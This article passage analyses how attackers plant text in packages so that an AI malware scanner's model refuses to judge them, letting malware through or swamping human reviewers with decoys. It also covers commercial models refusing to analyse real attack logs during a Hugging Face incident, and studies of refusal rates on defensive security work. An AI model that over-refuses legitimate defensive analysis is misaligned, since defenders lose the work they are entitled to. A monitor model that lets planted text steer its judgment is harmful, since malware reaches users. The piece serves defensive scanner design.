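A hypothetical registry scans 10,000 packages a day, of which 20 are malicious. Five of the 20 contain text that makes the scanner's model refuse to judge them, and the model judges the other 15 correctly. It also refuses 0.2% of the 9,980 harmless packages, or about 20, so it refuses about 25 packages in all.

If the scanner passes the 25 refused packages, it can miss all 5 malicious ones. If analysts review them at 20 minutes each, the work takes a little over eight hours. If the scanner blocks them, it stops the 5 malicious packages but also about 20 harmless ones.

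Suppose an attacker gets the same text into 500 of the harmless packages. The model refuses those 500, the 5 malicious packages and about 19 of the other harmless ones.

| What happens to refused packages | Normal day | With text in 500 harmless packages |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Up to 5 malicious packages missed | Up to 5 malicious packages missed |
| Review | 25 reviews | 524 reviews |
| Block | 20 harmless packages blocked | 519 harmless packages blocked |

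The reviews would now take about 175 hours a day, which is full-time work for 22 people. A team that could do only 50 reviews, chosen at random, would on average find fewer than one of the five malicious packages. ESET warns of a similar tactic, in which attackers steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval and exploit the delay.

The harm from blocking depends on whose packages contain the text. If the attacker created all 500 and nobody uses them, blocking them does almost no harm. If other people's software depends on them, blocking could stop hundreds of legitimate projects from updating. The text also becomes a much weaker sign of malice, because even without the 5 harmless packages from the earlier example, only about 1% of the packages that contain it would be malicious.

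Decoys don't change the results for passing in the table because passing already misses every package the attacker wanted to get through. On a normal day, reviewing is better than passing if a missed malicious package does more harm than the work of five reviews. With 500 decoys, the harm has to outweigh about 105 reviews, or 35 hours of work. A worm that steals credentials from many developers could easily do that much harm, so reviewing would still be worthwhile, but the registry might not have enough analysts to do it.

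An automated second check can reduce the number of refused packages that people must review. If it reached a reliable verdict on 90% of them, people would review two or three packages on a normal day and about 52 during the attack. The second check could combine a scan with the comments removed, a sandbox run and another model. Analysts could also save time by grouping packages that contain identical text. They shouldn't clear the whole group after finding one harmless package, because the malicious ones contain the same text.

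The operator also has to decide whether a package stays available while it waits for review. Hades stole data so soon after publication that a review the next morning would have come too late for some victims. A registry could briefly hold new versions of refused packages and leave older versions available, so most users could keep working. An urgent security fix would need a faster review, since delaying it could leave users exposed to attacks.

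### Are the models or the scanners at fault?

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, argues that aggressive refusals create blind spots that attackers will find. If a model refuses to process text that mentions a weapon, attackers have an easy way to interfere with any defence built on it. On this view, developers should make their models better at recognising when an analyst is examining dangerous text, because every customer inherits the same weakness.

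Others blame scanners that trust a single model. Socket, in an analysis Schneier quotes, calls the Hades comment a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems" and describes the vulnerable scanners as those that give a model the beginning of a file without clearly isolating it as untrusted data. ESET's advice also concerns the scanner's design and does not depend on the model refusing less often.

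The second argument better explains how malware gets through. In the worked example, the scanner misses five malicious packages only because it clears any package that has no verdict. The same rule would let malware through after a lost connection, so the scanner's developers would need to fix it even if models never refused. They can also fix it immediately, without waiting for a supplier to retrain a model.

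When the model refuses, even a well-built scanner can only pass the analysis to another system or a person, and Cisco Talos notes that waiting for a person may give attackers time to finish. Making the model refuse less often would reduce that work. If the refusal rate for harmless packages fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, the analysts in the example would have 10 fewer reviews on a normal day. The lower rate would hardly help against the 500 decoys unless the model also stopped refusing because of the planted text.

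The clearest case against the models, which involved no planted text, came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an attack by AI agents on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial language models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code.

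The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) gives a similar account but mentions only one unnamed American model.

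The scanner-design argument doesn't explain this case, because the investigators knew that the models had refused and had set up no automatic rule that could misinterpret the refusals. They still lost access to the tools they had planned to use. Hugging Face could recover because it had the computers and expertise to run another model. A hospital with a small security team might have had to read the logs by hand.

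Hugging Face says the incident is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing commercial models on real malicious material in advance. Cisco Talos suggests running a set of representative cases several times with the prompts and tools that analysts will use, and recording how often the model gives a usable answer. Such tests would also show how many refusals the scanner's own prompt causes.

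### Should defenders get models that refuse less?

Cisco Talos argues in *The safety penalty* that security teams should control their models' safeguards. Its main reason is that attackers can already use open models with few restrictions, so strict commercial models slow down only defenders. The argument is strongest for tasks that open models do well. Talos says open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but that the newest commercial models have stronger cyber skills. Safeguards on commercial models still keep those stronger skills from attackers.

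How much defenders would gain is also uncertain. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the normal version of Google's open model Gemma with a publicly released version whose refusals had been weakened, testing both on defensive work with vulnerable code. On Java repair tasks, 32.8% of the patches from the version with weaker refusals compiled, compared with 9.0% from the normal one. Compiling doesn't show that a patch fixes the vulnerability, but it is necessary before the patch can be used.

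The normal version did better on several simpler tasks, such as classifying vulnerabilities, especially when the prompt used neutral language. Both versions usually gave usable answers to the detection and localisation tasks, so outright refusals can't explain most of the differences there. A malware scanner's main task is closer to classification than to repair, so the study only weakly supports giving scanners less restricted models. Li and colleagues want developers to test both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they remain useful to defenders. They do not recommend removing safeguards.

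Less restricted access carries a risk even if every approved customer is honest. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the codes that give programs access to a model, in attacks on several victims. A stolen key to a model with fewer refusals would be even more valuable, and employees could also misuse their access. Talos wants security teams to be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily when authorised, which limits how long a thief or a dishonest employee could benefit.

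Running a model privately avoids the supplier's restrictions, but Talos acknowledges that the equipment is expensive and that most security teams don't employ the specialists needed. A team can rent computers for its own model, though dedicated capacity is often scarce and shared systems may be subject to the supplier's filters again. Talos also proposes that companies in the same industry pay for a shared model. The members would have to agree on its rules, and they would all need it at once during an attack on the whole industry.

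A supplier could relax the checks on what malware scanners send to the model while keeping the checks on what it returns. A scanner needs only a verdict and a short explanation of what the code does. If the supplier limited replies to these, a stolen key would be of little use for writing malware or getting weapons instructions, and the analysis could continue even if a comment in the code contained a weapons request. The supplier would still have to watch for people using the verdicts to test whether their own malware would pass. These limited replies would not have been enough for Hugging Face, whose investigators needed to reconstruct the attack in detail.
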